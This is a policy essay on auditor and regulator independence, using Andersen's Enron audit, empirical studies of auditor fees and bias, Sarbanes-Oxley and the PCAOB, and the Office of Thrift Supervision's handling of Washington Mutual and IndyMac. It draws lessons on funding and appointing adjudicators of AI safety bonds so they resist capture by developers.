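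The partners also estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, almost double the 2000 figure. CNN Money (2002) reported that this was a primary consideration in the decision. The conclusion that the Senate investigators quote from the email doesn't mention fees, and Andersen told The Independent (*Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago*) that the meeting was a standard annual review. The partners certainly considered the fees, but it is harder to show that they kept Enron because of them.

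The treatment of Carl Bass is stronger evidence of pressure. Bass was a partner in Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised the firm's auditors on difficult accounting questions. The Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999* reports that Bass began objecting that year to several of Enron's practices, including the use of its own stock to back derivative contracts. He also questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to record on a video-on-demand venture with Blockbuster.

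Enron executives complained to Duncan. Fox News' *Andersen whistleblower was removed* quotes the line "Client sees need to replace Carl" from an Andersen executive's handwritten notes. In March 2001, shortly after its chief executive, Joseph Berardino, visited Enron's headquarters, Andersen took Bass off the account at Enron's request. Enron's directors told the Senate investigators they had known nothing about it. The banks used the same tactic when they asked Moody's for more agreeable analysts.

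Enron also employed former Andersen accountants, including Richard Causey, its chief accounting officer, and Sherron Watkins, another senior accountant. Auditors can find it awkward to challenge a former colleague, but it is hard to trace any particular audit decision to these personal ties. The ties could also help, as when Watkins warned Andersen and Enron's chairman in August 2001 that Enron could collapse in accounting scandals.

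### A small client for the firm and a large one for Houston

Berardino argued in January 2002 that Enron's fees could not have corrupted Andersen because, as CFO reported, they made up a fraction of 1% of its total. His arithmetic was right, since Andersen earned roughly $9 billion worldwide in 2001 and Enron's $52 million was about 0.6% of that. For the firm as a whole, losing Enron would have been a minor setback compared with the disaster of a ruined reputation.

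But partners in the Houston office, not the firm as a whole, signed the audit, and Enron was a very large client for them. Duncan's standing in the firm depended largely on Enron.

The inequality from the earlier model gives different answers for the firm and for its lead partner. Suppose, for illustration, that objecting strongly to the accounts carried a 50% chance of losing Enron, and that approving them carried a 10% chance of a scandal that would destroy Andersen. On average, objecting would cost the firm $26 million a year in revenue, and approving would cost it $900 million. A lead partner who earns $1 million a year, and would lose the job if Enron left or Andersen collapsed, would lose an average of $500,000 a year by objecting and $100,000 by approving, so the partner should approve the accounts while the firm should object.

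A firm can try to close this gap by giving people with less at stake a say in the decision. Andersen's Professional Standards Group could have provided this check, since its members did not depend on Enron. But the Houston team could overrule the group, and prosecutors later alleged that it did. Enron could also get one of the group's members taken off its account. If a large arbitration or accounting firm with many other clients adjudicates an AI bond, the person who writes the ruling must not depend on the developer either, and any internal reviewer needs the power to block the ruling.

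### How Andersen ended

Andersen's downfall began with shredded documents. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), reproduced by Justia, Andersen's lawyers thought by October 9, 2001 that an SEC investigation was "highly probable". The next day, a partner urged staff at a training meeting to follow the firm's document policy, and said that if material was destroyed under the policy the day before a lawsuit, "that's great".

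Enron announced a $1.01 billion charge against its earnings on October 16, 2001. A week later David Duncan, the Andersen partner in charge of the Enron audit, told his team to comply with the firm's document retention policy, and Andersen employees destroyed large numbers of paper and electronic records. They stopped on November 9, after the SEC had served Andersen with a subpoena.

Prosecutors charged the whole firm with obstruction in March 2002. Time reported that large clients such as Merck, Freddie Mac and Delta were already leaving. The jury declared itself deadlocked after seven days, then convicted Andersen three days later. By the end of August the firm had stopped auditing public companies. In May 2005, when almost nothing of the firm remained, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions had allowed jurors to convict even if Andersen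 honestly believed it was acting lawfully.

Andersen lost far more than its partners could reasonably have predicted when they approved the Raptors. The criminal case concerned the shredding, not the audits. In June 2001, Andersen had settled an SEC case over its audits of Waste Management, another company that had overstated its profits, for a penalty of $7 million, which was less than Enron paid it in two months. A penalty deters an auditor only if the auditor expects it, and Andersen's experience up to 2001 suggested that it could afford the penalty for a failed audit.

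Some writers think that Andersen took too much of the blame. Morrison (2004) points out that some of Enron's errors arose in quarterly statements, which the law did not require anyone to audit, and raises the possibility that Enron misstated its equity deliberately. Andersen dismissed the Powers report as an attempt by Enron's board to shift blame (quoted in CNN Money, *Enron scathed in report*, 2002). A client that lies can deceive an honest auditor, but that does not explain why Andersen removed a partner who had seen several of the problems.

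### Do auditors go easier on valuable clients?

Enron became famous because its audit failed so badly, which means the case can't show how often dependence on a client affects an audit. Researchers have looked for the effect across thousands of companies, mostly using one of two indirect measures because nobody can observe an auditor's honesty directly.

The first is the going-concern opinion, a warning that a company may not survive the next year. Clients dislike these warnings, so a lenient auditor should give fewer. The second is a company's discretionary accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit not yet received or paid in cash, such as sales that customers have yet to pay for. Researchers estimate the normal level from a company's industry, sales growth and equipment, and treat the rest, the discretionary part, as a sign that managers may have adjusted the figures.

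Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, were among the first to study auditors' dependence on clients at the level of the local office. They matched 6,747 US companies that the largest accounting firms audited in 1996 to the 499 offices that signed their audit reports. Each firm's largest client accounted for less than 0.2% of the total sales of the firm's clients, but the average client accounted for about 8% of the total sales of its local office's clients.

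Reynolds and Francis found that audit offices were somewhat more likely to give going-concern warnings to the clients they depended on most, the opposite of what we would expect if dependence made auditors lenient. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, 224 received such a warning. A client that made up 17% of an office's list instead of 7% was estimated to have about 13% higher odds of receiving one, though the result narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. In a sample of 4,952 companies, the more important clients also had smaller discretionary accruals. Reynolds and Francis conclude that auditors are stricter with large clients because a failed audit there would bring bigger lawsuits and more damage to their reputation.

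This finding seriously challenges the lesson usually drawn from Enron, but the study could hardly have detected a case like Enron. Companies did not yet publish what they paid their auditors, so Reynolds and Francis estimated each client's importance from the logarithm of its sales, which shrinks large differences. On this measure, a company with $100 billion in sales, about Enron's level in 2000, is only 1.6 times as important as one with $100 million. The result therefore applies better to ordinary variation among clients than to one very large client in a single office. Francis, who held a professorship named after the accounting firm KPMG, sent the paper to the SEC while it was considering limits on auditors' consulting work.

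From early 2001 the SEC required companies to publish their auditors' fees, which let researchers directly test the effect of consulting. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, collected the fees from proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before annual meetings. Companies that paid their auditors more for consulting had larger discretionary accruals. They were also more likely to report earnings that slightly beat expectations, which can be a sign that managers adjusted the result to do so. Companies that paid higher audit fees had smaller discretionary accruals and were less likely to slightly beat expectations.

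An earlier version, *The Relation Between Auditor's Fees for Non-Audit Services* (Johnson, Nelson and Frankel, 2002), used proxy statements that companies filed between February 5 and June 15, 2001. It found that consulting fees were associated with meeting or narrowly beating analysts' forecasts, but not with meeting other earnings targets. Companies with an unexpectedly high proportion of consulting fees also saw their share prices fall relative to others on the day they disclosed it. At least some investors seem to have regarded the fees as a bad sign.

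DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, reached a different answer using going-concern opinions. They found no significant link between these opinions and consulting fees, audit fees or the two combined, and the result held when they changed their statistical methods. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies*, a study of financially stressed manufacturers, also found no link with consulting fees, but companies that paid higher audit fees were more likely to receive a going-concern opinion.

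Both sets of findings can be right, because the two kinds of judgement carry different risks for the auditor. If a company goes bankrupt soon after a clean opinion, everyone can see that the auditor gave no warning, and investors may sue, so *p* in the earlier model is high. Generous accruals are much harder for outsiders to prove wrong, so *p* is low and the client's goodwill matters more. Accruals are also a noisy measure of leniency. Companies that buy a lot of consulting may be growing or restructuring, which can produce unusual accruals even if the auditor isn't lenient.

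The size of the audit office also seems to matter. *The effect of big four office size on audit quality* reports that larger offices allowed less earnings management and issued more going-concern opinions, after controlling for each client's size and its importance to the office. Larger offices may depend less on any one client, but they also have more expertise, and the finding does not separate these two explanations.

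Even if auditors are honest, companies may choose among them for a favourable opinion, as arrangers did with rating agencies. Early studies found little sign of this, because companies that changed auditors often went on receiving bad opinions. Lennox (2000), a study of UK companies, showed why that evidence is misleading. Suppose a struggling company has an 80% chance of a bad opinion if it keeps its auditor and a 60% chance if it switches. It will probably get a bad opinion either way, so comparing its opinions before and after the switch would show no benefit, even though switching cut its risk by a quarter.

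Lennox therefore estimated what opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice. Both the companies that switched auditors and those that stayed would have been more likely to receive a bad opinion. On this evidence, companies shopped for opinions successfully, partly by keeping auditors who suited them. The estimates depend on how well a statistical model predicts opinions that no auditor gave, so they are less direct than a count of actual opinions. They still suggest that the power to keep an adjudicator can be as useful to a developer as the power to replace one.

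### Bias that auditors do not notice

The studies of fees assume that an auditor weighs the client's money against the risk of getting caught. Psychologists have found that money can also change what the auditor believes. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave participants the same information about a company for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one side. The auditors gave a public valuation and then a private estimate, and the experimenters paid them according to the accuracy of the private estimate.

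The sellers' auditors valued the company more highly than the buyers' auditors did, and the gap persisted in their private estimates, where accuracy paid better. Auditors who were only flattering a client should have given unbiased estimates there, so Moore and colleagues conclude that the participants believed their own biased figures. The bias appeared even though the client was imaginary and the experiment was short.

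Professional training does not seem to remove this bias. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes a similar test on 139 auditors from a large accounting firm, who read five ambiguous cases and judged whether the accounting complied with the rules. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve the accounts than those who imagined working for an outside party. The cases were hypothetical, with no colleagues to review the work and no threat of a lawsuit, so the size of the effect in a real audit could be quite different.

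People look harder for flaws in evidence they dislike than in evidence they welcome, and ambiguous questions give them more room to do this. An auditor can find a tolerable reason for each of Enron's transactions and still approve a set of accounts that an outsider would reject at once. Duncan's note about practices that "push limits" reads more like this kind of reasoning than like a decision to commit fraud.

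Disclosing a conflict of interest lets people discount the advice they receive, but it can also make that advice more biased. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure by asking people to guess the value of the coins in a jar. The guessers saw the jar only briefly and received a figure from an adviser who had studied it more closely. Advisers paid for the guesser's accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $20 on average when the experimenters kept the incentive secret, and about $24 when they disclosed it to the guessers.

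The guessers discounted the advice after the disclosure, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, and their guesses were less accurate than those of people who had not been told about the conflict. The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected a discount, or because they felt it was fair to mislead someone who had been warned. In an audit, the second reason could influence the auditor without anyone noticing.

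Enron's case fits this result. Its 2001 proxy statement disclosed Andersen's audit and consulting fees months before the collapse, but few investors appear to have acted on the information. A developer could likewise publish every payment it made to a bond's adjudicator without making the adjudicator less inclined to believe the developer's account.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, while Andersen was collapsing. The act left companies paying for their own audits, but it changed most of the other terms:

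- **Payment.** An audit firm may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits, including internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems. It can still sell tax advice with the approval of the company's audit committee. Whalen (2016), in *The Issuer-Pays Model*, adds that auditors may not accept commissions or fees that depend on the result.
- **Appointment.** A committee of independent directors now hires, pays and dismisses the auditor, in place of the company's managers.
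- **Rotation.** The partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years. The firm can stay indefinitely.
- **Staff movement.** An audit firm can't audit a company for a year after a member of its audit team becomes the company's chief executive or a top financial officer.
- **Oversight.** A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. Before 2002 the profession had largely supervised itself.

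The limits on consulting reduce *V*, the value of the work an honest auditor could lose. At Enron, they would have removed around half the fees Enron paid Andersen. Partner rotation limits how long one person can build a career on a single client, but losing a big account in the third year still hurts the partner.

The effect of moving the power to appoint auditors from managers to directors is harder to judge. Enron already had an audit committee whose charter required it to ensure the auditor's independence, and the committee formally reviewed that independence every year. Its chairman, Jaedicke, rarely had contact with Andersen outside official meetings, and the other members whom Senate investigators interviewed had never contacted Andersen about Enron outside those meetings. Giving directors the power to appoint the auditor helps only if they are willing to use it against the managers.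 For an AI safety bond, a panel of the developer's own directors would be a weak substitute for an outside appointing body.

The biggest change from the old system is how the PCAOB is funded. Public companies pay an annual levy in proportion to their market value, brokers and dealers have paid a share since 2011, and the SEC approves the budget. A company that dislikes an inspection can't withhold its payment or send it to a competing regulator. An industry levy on AI developers could fund a bond's adjudicator in the same way, but with only a handful of large developers, each would supply a much bigger part of the budget.

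The PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies every year and other firms at least once every three years. Inspectors re-examine selected audits, a form of back-check. They found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These rates overstate the problem across all audits because inspectors choose many of the riskier ones. A poorly supported opinion can also still be correct. But the rates do show that more than twenty years of reform had not made careful work routine.

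Lamoreaux (2016) provides better evidence that inspections help. It compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies whose work the PCAOB could inspect with others whose governments blocked inspections. The auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern opinions and reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls, and their clients showed less sign of managing their earnings. The countries that blocked inspections may differ in other ways that affect audits, but the threat of inspection appears to have made auditors stricter.

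Inspectors can also become dependent on the firms they inspect. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists came from PCAOB employees, some of whom had moved to KPMG or hoped to. KPMG staff then reworked some of the audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, the firm paid a $50 million penalty to settle the SEC's case. The levy protected the PCAOB's income but did not remove its employees' incentive to please a firm that might hire them.

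### The audit regulator in 2026

Secure funding has also not protected the PCAOB from the SEC, which appoints its five board members. Congress had allowed the SEC to dismiss them only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB in 2010, and the SEC can now remove them at will. It dismissed the chair in 2021 after a change of administration, and the next chair resigned in 2025 at the request of a new SEC chair. That year the House voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate's rules kept the measure out of the final budget bill.

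The PCAOB survives under a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis. The SEC hosted the swearing-in of another new member, Kyle Hauptman, on August 10, 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB swears in board member Kyle Hauptman*). The board has since approved a strategy for 2026 to 2030 and a 2027 budget of $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Its 2025 budget was about $400 million.

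The PCAOB is also loosening some of its rules. In June 2026 it proposed to withdraw parts of the quality-control standards it had adopted two years earlier. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that these include a requirement for the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks. Some of these changes may save money without weakening audits. But the companies that pay the levy got a less demanding regulator without having to threaten its income, because the SEC could replace the PCAOB's leaders.

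The SEC plans to ease other audit rules from the years after Enron. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that accounting firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees they could lose as a result. These fees give auditors a financial reason to defend strict rules, which they once had a financial reason to resist.

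## The US thrift supervisor and the theory of regulatory capture

Developers could not hire or dismiss a government agency that ruled on AI safety bonds, but a public agency can still depend on the firms it supervises. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a bureau of the US Treasury, supervised thrifts, which are savings banks that lend mostly to home buyers. Congress created it in 1989 in response to the savings and loan crisis, a wave of thrift failures. By 2007 it supervised Washington Mutual, IndyMac and Countrywide, three large mortgage lenders, none of which survived 2008 as an independent company.

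### Fees that a lender could take elsewhere

Fees from thrifts paid for most of the budget of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and came to $267.3 million in 2008, according to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010). A lender that disliked its supervisor could get a different one by changing its charter, the licence under which it operated. OTS supervised lenders with thrift charters, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another Treasury bureau that charges fees, supervised those with national bank charters. State banking departments supervised lenders with state charters, together with either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

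When a lender left OTS, the agency lost that lender's fees. In the earlier model, those fees are *V*, and *d* is how much a strict finding raises the chance that the lender leaves. The fees paid the salaries of OTS's staff, although the staff did not share in profits as Andersen's partners did. An agency that lost enough lenders would also have had little reason to exist.

In November 2006 Countrywide announced that it would give up its national bank charter and transfer $88.9 billion of assets to a thrift charter. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) called the move a win for OTS and a loss for the OCC and the Federal Reserve, and noted that some people considered OTS more tolerant. OTS approved the change, which was to take effect on March 12, 2007. Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, said the change "aligns the regulatory supervision of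 the company with our strategic objectives", according to National Mortgage News.

Countrywide had an ordinary business reason to move to OTS, since a thrift charter suited a home lender and gave it one supervisor for both the bank and its parent company. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) cites the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission for a less flattering reason, which is that other supervisors were becoming stricter. The OCC had begun to look harder at Countrywide's property appraisals, and the Federal Reserve had criticised option ARMs, adjustable-rate mortgages on which borrowers could pay less than the interest due and let the debt grow. Even if OTS promised Countrywide nothing for moving, every supervisor could see that being strict might drive a bank to another supervisor.

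### Washington Mutual's 545 findings

Washington Mutual, with more than $300 billion in assets, was the largest lender OTS supervised. It supplied 12% to 15% of OTS's fee income between 2003 and 2008, or at least $30 million a year, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*. By comparison, Enron had supplied about 0.6% of Andersen's revenue.

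OTS examiners did look for problems at Washington Mutual, spending 17,825 hours on the 2003 examination and more than 31,000 hours on each of the two that began in 2007. From 2003 to 2008 they recorded 545 findings, including 67 criticisms, the most serious grade. They found loans with implausible stated incomes, wrong loan-to-value ratios and missing documents. In 2003 the bank's own reviewers found errors in 29% of the loans it obtained through outside brokers and lenders, against a limit of 8%. In 2007 the bank had the equivalent of 14 full-time staff overseeing more than 34,000 brokers. The examiners warned in 2005 that "the current market environment is masking potentially higher credit risk".

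Even so, OTS rated the bank fundamentally sound every year from 2001 to 2007, giving it an overall 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The inspectors general asked the examiners why they had not given the bank's loans a worse rating, and the examiners replied that the bank was making money and borrowers were still paying. Under OTS's own guidance, profits did not excuse a high exposure to credit risk. Washington Mutual made almost $618 billion of home loans from 2005 to 2007, while the same findings kept recurring.

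OTS relied largely on Washington Mutual's own database to track whether the bank had fixed the problems. In 2006 the bank stopped marking which findings were repeats. When examiners found serious faults in a business line, the bank often replaced the manager and then asked for time for the new one to fix them.

OTS could issue a formal order, and its policy generally called for one when a lender broke promises to correct its faults. It issued one to Washington Mutual in 2007 over money-laundering controls, but never issued one over the bank's lending. In February 2008, after the bank began losing money, OTS lowered the bank's rating to 3 and asked its board to pass a resolution to fix the problems. The bank's own regulatory relations officer wrote the resolution. Two OTS officials objected that it required no specific corrections, but the director of OTS's western region approved it.

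That summer OTS drafted a stronger but still informal agreement. Washington Mutual's chief executive pressed for delay by email, and at the bank's request OTS dropped a requirement for an outside consultant to review the board's oversight. OTS signed the agreement on September 7 and closed the bank on September 25, after depositors had withdrawn $16.7 billion in about a week.

The FDIC had more to lose, because it estimated that liquidating Washington Mutual would cost about $41.5 billion, enough to empty its insurance fund. JPMorgan Chase's purchase of the bank spared it any loss. OTS resisted giving FDIC examiners more access, and an agreement between the agencies required the FDIC to show that a bank was high-risk before it could see the records it needed to judge the risk. In 2008 the FDIC argued for a rating of 4, and OTS agreed only a week before the bank closed. But the FDIC had not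 challenged the rating before 2008, and it chose not to use its own enforcement powers because the procedure was cumbersome.

The inspectors general concede they can only speculate about whether earlier action would have saved Washington Mutual. The evidence that the bank's fees influenced OTS is also indirect. OTS's director, John Reich, called the bank "my largest constituent", and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded in 2011 that OTS officials had treated the banks they oversaw as constituents instead of keeping them at arm's length.

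### IndyMac's backdated capital

An OTS official let IndyMac, a California thrift, change the capital figure that determined its legal status. A thrift counted as well capitalised if its capital was at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets. Below 10%, it needed the FDIC's permission to accept brokered deposits, which is money that brokers place with banks on behalf of savers.

In May 2008 IndyMac's auditor, Ernst & Young, proposed corrections that would have put IndyMac below the "well capitalized" threshold as of March 31. On May 9 IndyMac's chief executive held a call with the auditor and the director of OTS's western region, the office that had accepted Washington Mutual's draft resolution two months earlier. The chief executive asked whether IndyMac could count money from its parent company as if it had arrived by the end of March, and the director agreed. The parent paid in $50 million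 that day, and IndyMac backdated $18 million of it, the amount it needed to meet the threshold.

The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) found that the director had not asked for any supporting documents. Ernst & Young accepted the entry only because OTS had approved it, so the auditor's check added nothing to the supervisor's. ProPublica reports that the inspector general thought OTS should have classed IndyMac as a troubled institution as early as that same month. OTS closed IndyMac on July 11, at an estimated cost of $10.7 billion to the insurance fund.

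Five other thrifts had backdated capital. OTS's senior deputy director had instructed one of them to do it. OTS objected to another thrift's backdating but let the entry stand when the thrift went ahead. It discovered two more cases afterwards and let those entries stand, one of them because the deadline for corrections had passed. It made only one thrift reverse the entry.

Fees may have had little to do with this. The finance chief of one of the five told OTS examiners that reporting a lower capital status could set off a cash crisis and threaten the thrift's survival. A supervisor who believed that would hesitate to insist on the true figure, whoever paid their salary.

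The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished OTS and, as HousingWire reported, required the OCC to absorb its operations by July 21, 2011. The OCC still charges banks fees, and a bank can still leave it for a state charter. Agarwal and colleagues note that many small banks reportedly left after OTS merged into the OCC.

### What economists mean by capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions steadily shift toward the interests of the firms it regulates. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) treated it as the expected result of regulation rather than an occasional failure. The few members of an industry each gain a great deal from a favourable rule, while the cost is spread across millions of people who each lose too little to organise. The industry can also supply the votes and money that politicians need.

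Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to limit the new competition from trucking. Limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mostly carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete. In Stigler's account, firms often want regulation because it can keep out rivals. A large AI developer might welcome a compulsory $500 million bond that a start-up could not afford. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a similar tactic, in which technology companies promote their own practices as the standard, knowing that competitors with fewer resources will struggle to comply.

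Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) explains why an industry rarely gets everything it wants from its regulator. In the paper's model, a regulator sets a price to maximise political support. A higher price pleases producers and angers consumers, so the regulator raises it until a further increase would lose as much support as it gained. The resulting price lies between the competitive and monopoly prices. Peltzman predicted that regulators would protect producers more in a slump and consumers more in a boom.

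Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991) modelled the agency separately from the politicians it serves. In their model, a firm knows whether its costs are low, but Congress does not. The agency sometimes finds proof that they are low, which it can pass on to Congress or hide. If Congress sees the proof, it cuts what the firm may earn, so the firm will bribe the agency to hide it. The firm can offer favours such as future jobs, but giving an official a dollar's worth of benefit this way costs the firm more than a dollar. Congress can prevent the deal by rewarding the agency for disclosure at least as generously as the firm could bribe it.

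Suppose that hiding the proof is worth $100 million to the firm, and that each dollar of benefit to officials costs it $5. The firm can then offer them up to $20 million, and Congress must pay them as much to reveal the proof. At the same rate, a developer trying to save a $500 million bond could offer $100 million. Governments would not pay officials that much for finding a breach, so they would have to make favours harder to deliver, for example by barring officials from later jobs with developers, or reduce the amount at stake. Laffont and Tirole found that reducing the stakes is usually the best response, but a smaller bond also deters less.

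In the model, the agency can hide evidence but cannot invent it. If the same is true of a bond's adjudicator, a wrongful clearance is easier to buy than a wrongful forfeiture, because the adjudicator can ignore a damaging record but would have to forge one to prove a breach that never happened.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), object that people allege capture far more often than they prove it. They say proof requires a defensible account of what the public interest required, evidence that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry, and evidence that the industry intended and worked for that shift. A lenient decision alone isn't proof, because the regulator may have been mistaken, short of staff or following a policy voters had chosen.

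OTS meets the first two conditions fairly well, since its own handbook called for formal action and it instead took informal action late. The third is harder to establish. Washington Mutual's executives plainly worked to weaken and delay the 2008 agreements, but there is less evidence that they caused the satisfactory ratings of earlier years, when many people outside OTS also expected house prices to keep rising. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, in which the regulation still does some net good. Whether capture is weak or strong therefore affects whether an agency should be repaired or replaced.

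### Influence without bribery

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) points out that capture need not involve corruption. OTS's fees could have influenced its decisions even if no official personally took money from a lender, because a director who wants to avoid layoffs has a reason to keep the biggest payer content. Changing how the agency is funded can remove this pressure.

A different source of funding would not stop individual officials from favouring a future employer, as some credit analysts did, but barring them from joining supervised firms for some years can help.

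Relying on a firm for information can distort a regulator's decisions even when nobody has a selfish motive. OTS tracked Washington Mutual's progress largely through the bank's own database, so the bank influenced what its supervisor knew. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, firms know much more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources, and gives AI tools as a prime example. An agency would need its own records and technical staff to resist this.

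A shared outlook is the hardest influence to remove. Officials who sincerely believe that an industry needs freedom will clear that industry without any inducement. In the same volume as Carpenter and Moss, James Kwak argues that regulators may adopt an industry's views because they identify with its people, respect their status or move in the same circles. According to ProPublica, OTS called the banks it oversaw "customers". ProPublica also describes a 2003 photograph of James Gilleran, then the head of OTS, with the head of the FDIC and banking lobbyists, in which Gilleran holds a chainsaw to show what he meant to do to regulation.

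### Supervisors who took turns at the same banks

One bank's failure cannot show how much incentives affect a supervisor's judgement, because banks choose their supervisors and weak banks may choose lenient ones. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem in a study published in its final form in 2014. A 1994 law had led federal and state supervisors to take turns examining state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. Because the banks did not choose whose turn it was, any consistent difference between federal and state ratings should come from the supervisors.

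The study covers 1996 to 2010 and uses the same 1-to-5 scale that OTS applied to Washington Mutual. Federal supervisors made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse, so they were roughly twice as likely as state supervisors to downgrade a bank. State supervisors made 55% of the upgrades, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion.

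Banks that federal supervisors had rated worse than state supervisors did were more likely to get into serious trouble later, which suggests that the federal ratings were not simply too harsh. A bank's chance of becoming a problem bank was 40% higher when the past gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger. Loans grew no more slowly under federal supervisors, so their strictness does not appear to have restricted lending, at least in the short run. State officials objected to the study. In a press report reproduced on the website *Sumit Agarwal*, a critic named Haraf alleges bias because two of the four authors worked in the Federal Reserve system.

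The findings on careers contradict the simplest theory of capture, in which examiners are lenient because they hope for jobs in finance. Agarwal and colleagues used online CVs to estimate what share of each state's examiners later found such jobs, and states with a higher share were stricter on banks. They suggest that banks hire the most capable examiners, who are also better at finding problems. States that spent more on training were also stricter.

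This evidence compares averages across states and does not match examiners to the banks that later hired them, so it could miss an examiner who favoured one future employer. The abstract of Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) lists capture by the industry among the possible explanations, but the 2013 version of the paper finds no support for corruption, including revolving doors.

Concern for the local economy explained more. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its supervisors and the federal ones was about 50% wider. Peltzman's theory predicts this leniency in bad times, but such leniency can arise without any favour from the industry. A state official may believe, perhaps correctly, that local people will lose jobs and loans if a bank closes.

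### How much the fees explain

The OCC also charged fees, yet people in the industry regarded it as stricter than OTS. Countrywide left the OCC when the regulator began to question its appraisals, and Washington Mutual's chief risk officer found OTS more lenient, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Fees alone therefore cannot explain OTS's leniency. OTS also depended heavily on one lender and had leaders who favoured light regulation.

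The OCC's reputation may have been good only by comparison. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction* argues that both agencies came to see banks as customers and avoided actions that might lead them to switch supervisors and take their fees with them. The Center is an advocacy group that wanted Congress to make a new agency responsible for consumer protection, so it had reason to fault both.

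The alternating examinations offer a little more evidence. State supervisors charge banks for supervision, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge for examinations. Agarwal and colleagues had no data on the fees, but larger banks pay more. State leniency was about 30% greater for banks one standard deviation larger. Larger banks also employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily afford to change charters, so the fees may not be the cause.

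When Agarwal and colleagues added national banks and thrifts to their data, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC still gave worse ratings than state supervisors did to the same banks. The ratings of the OCC and OTS did not differ significantly from those of the states. The two stricter agencies were therefore the two that did not charge for examinations. Agarwal and colleagues draw no conclusion about the OCC and OTS, because lenders had chosen those supervisors, but the pattern is what one would expect if fees made supervisors somewhat more lenient.

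### A public agency as the bond's adjudicator

A compulsory levy like the US audit regulator's would stop developers from taking their fees elsewhere only if a single agency ruled on every AI safety bond. If developers could choose among competing state or national schemes, they could again threaten to leave. Agarwal and colleagues found that more new banks opened in, or moved to, states whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones.

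An agency can also clear a developer by doing nothing. OTS accurately recorded the faults at Washington Mutual but kept delaying action on them. If a bond returns to the developer on a fixed date and the agency is still gathering evidence then, it has in effect ruled that there was no breach. The law would have to require that the money stay in escrow until the agency rules, and set a deadline for the ruling.

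Even a well-funded and competent agency may hesitate to penalise a firm that it thinks too important to harm. In March 2013 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told a Senate committee that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because charges could damage the economy. He later denied that any bank was too big to prosecute. A government could be similarly reluctant to penalise an AI developer if its departments relied on the developer's models, or if it saw the company as vital to competition with another country. The adjudicator's superiors would then have a reason to want the developer cleared, and no change to the adjudicator's funding would remove it.

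A bond reduces this difficulty in one respect, because forfeiture is a milder penalty than closing a bank, which was OTS's strongest measure. The developer has already set the money aside, and losing $500 million would not bankrupt a large AI company, so an official can order forfeiture with less fear of the consequences. But a finding of breach might also bring lawsuits or drive away customers, and officials would be more afraid to order the forfeiture of a bond large enough to deter the richest developers.

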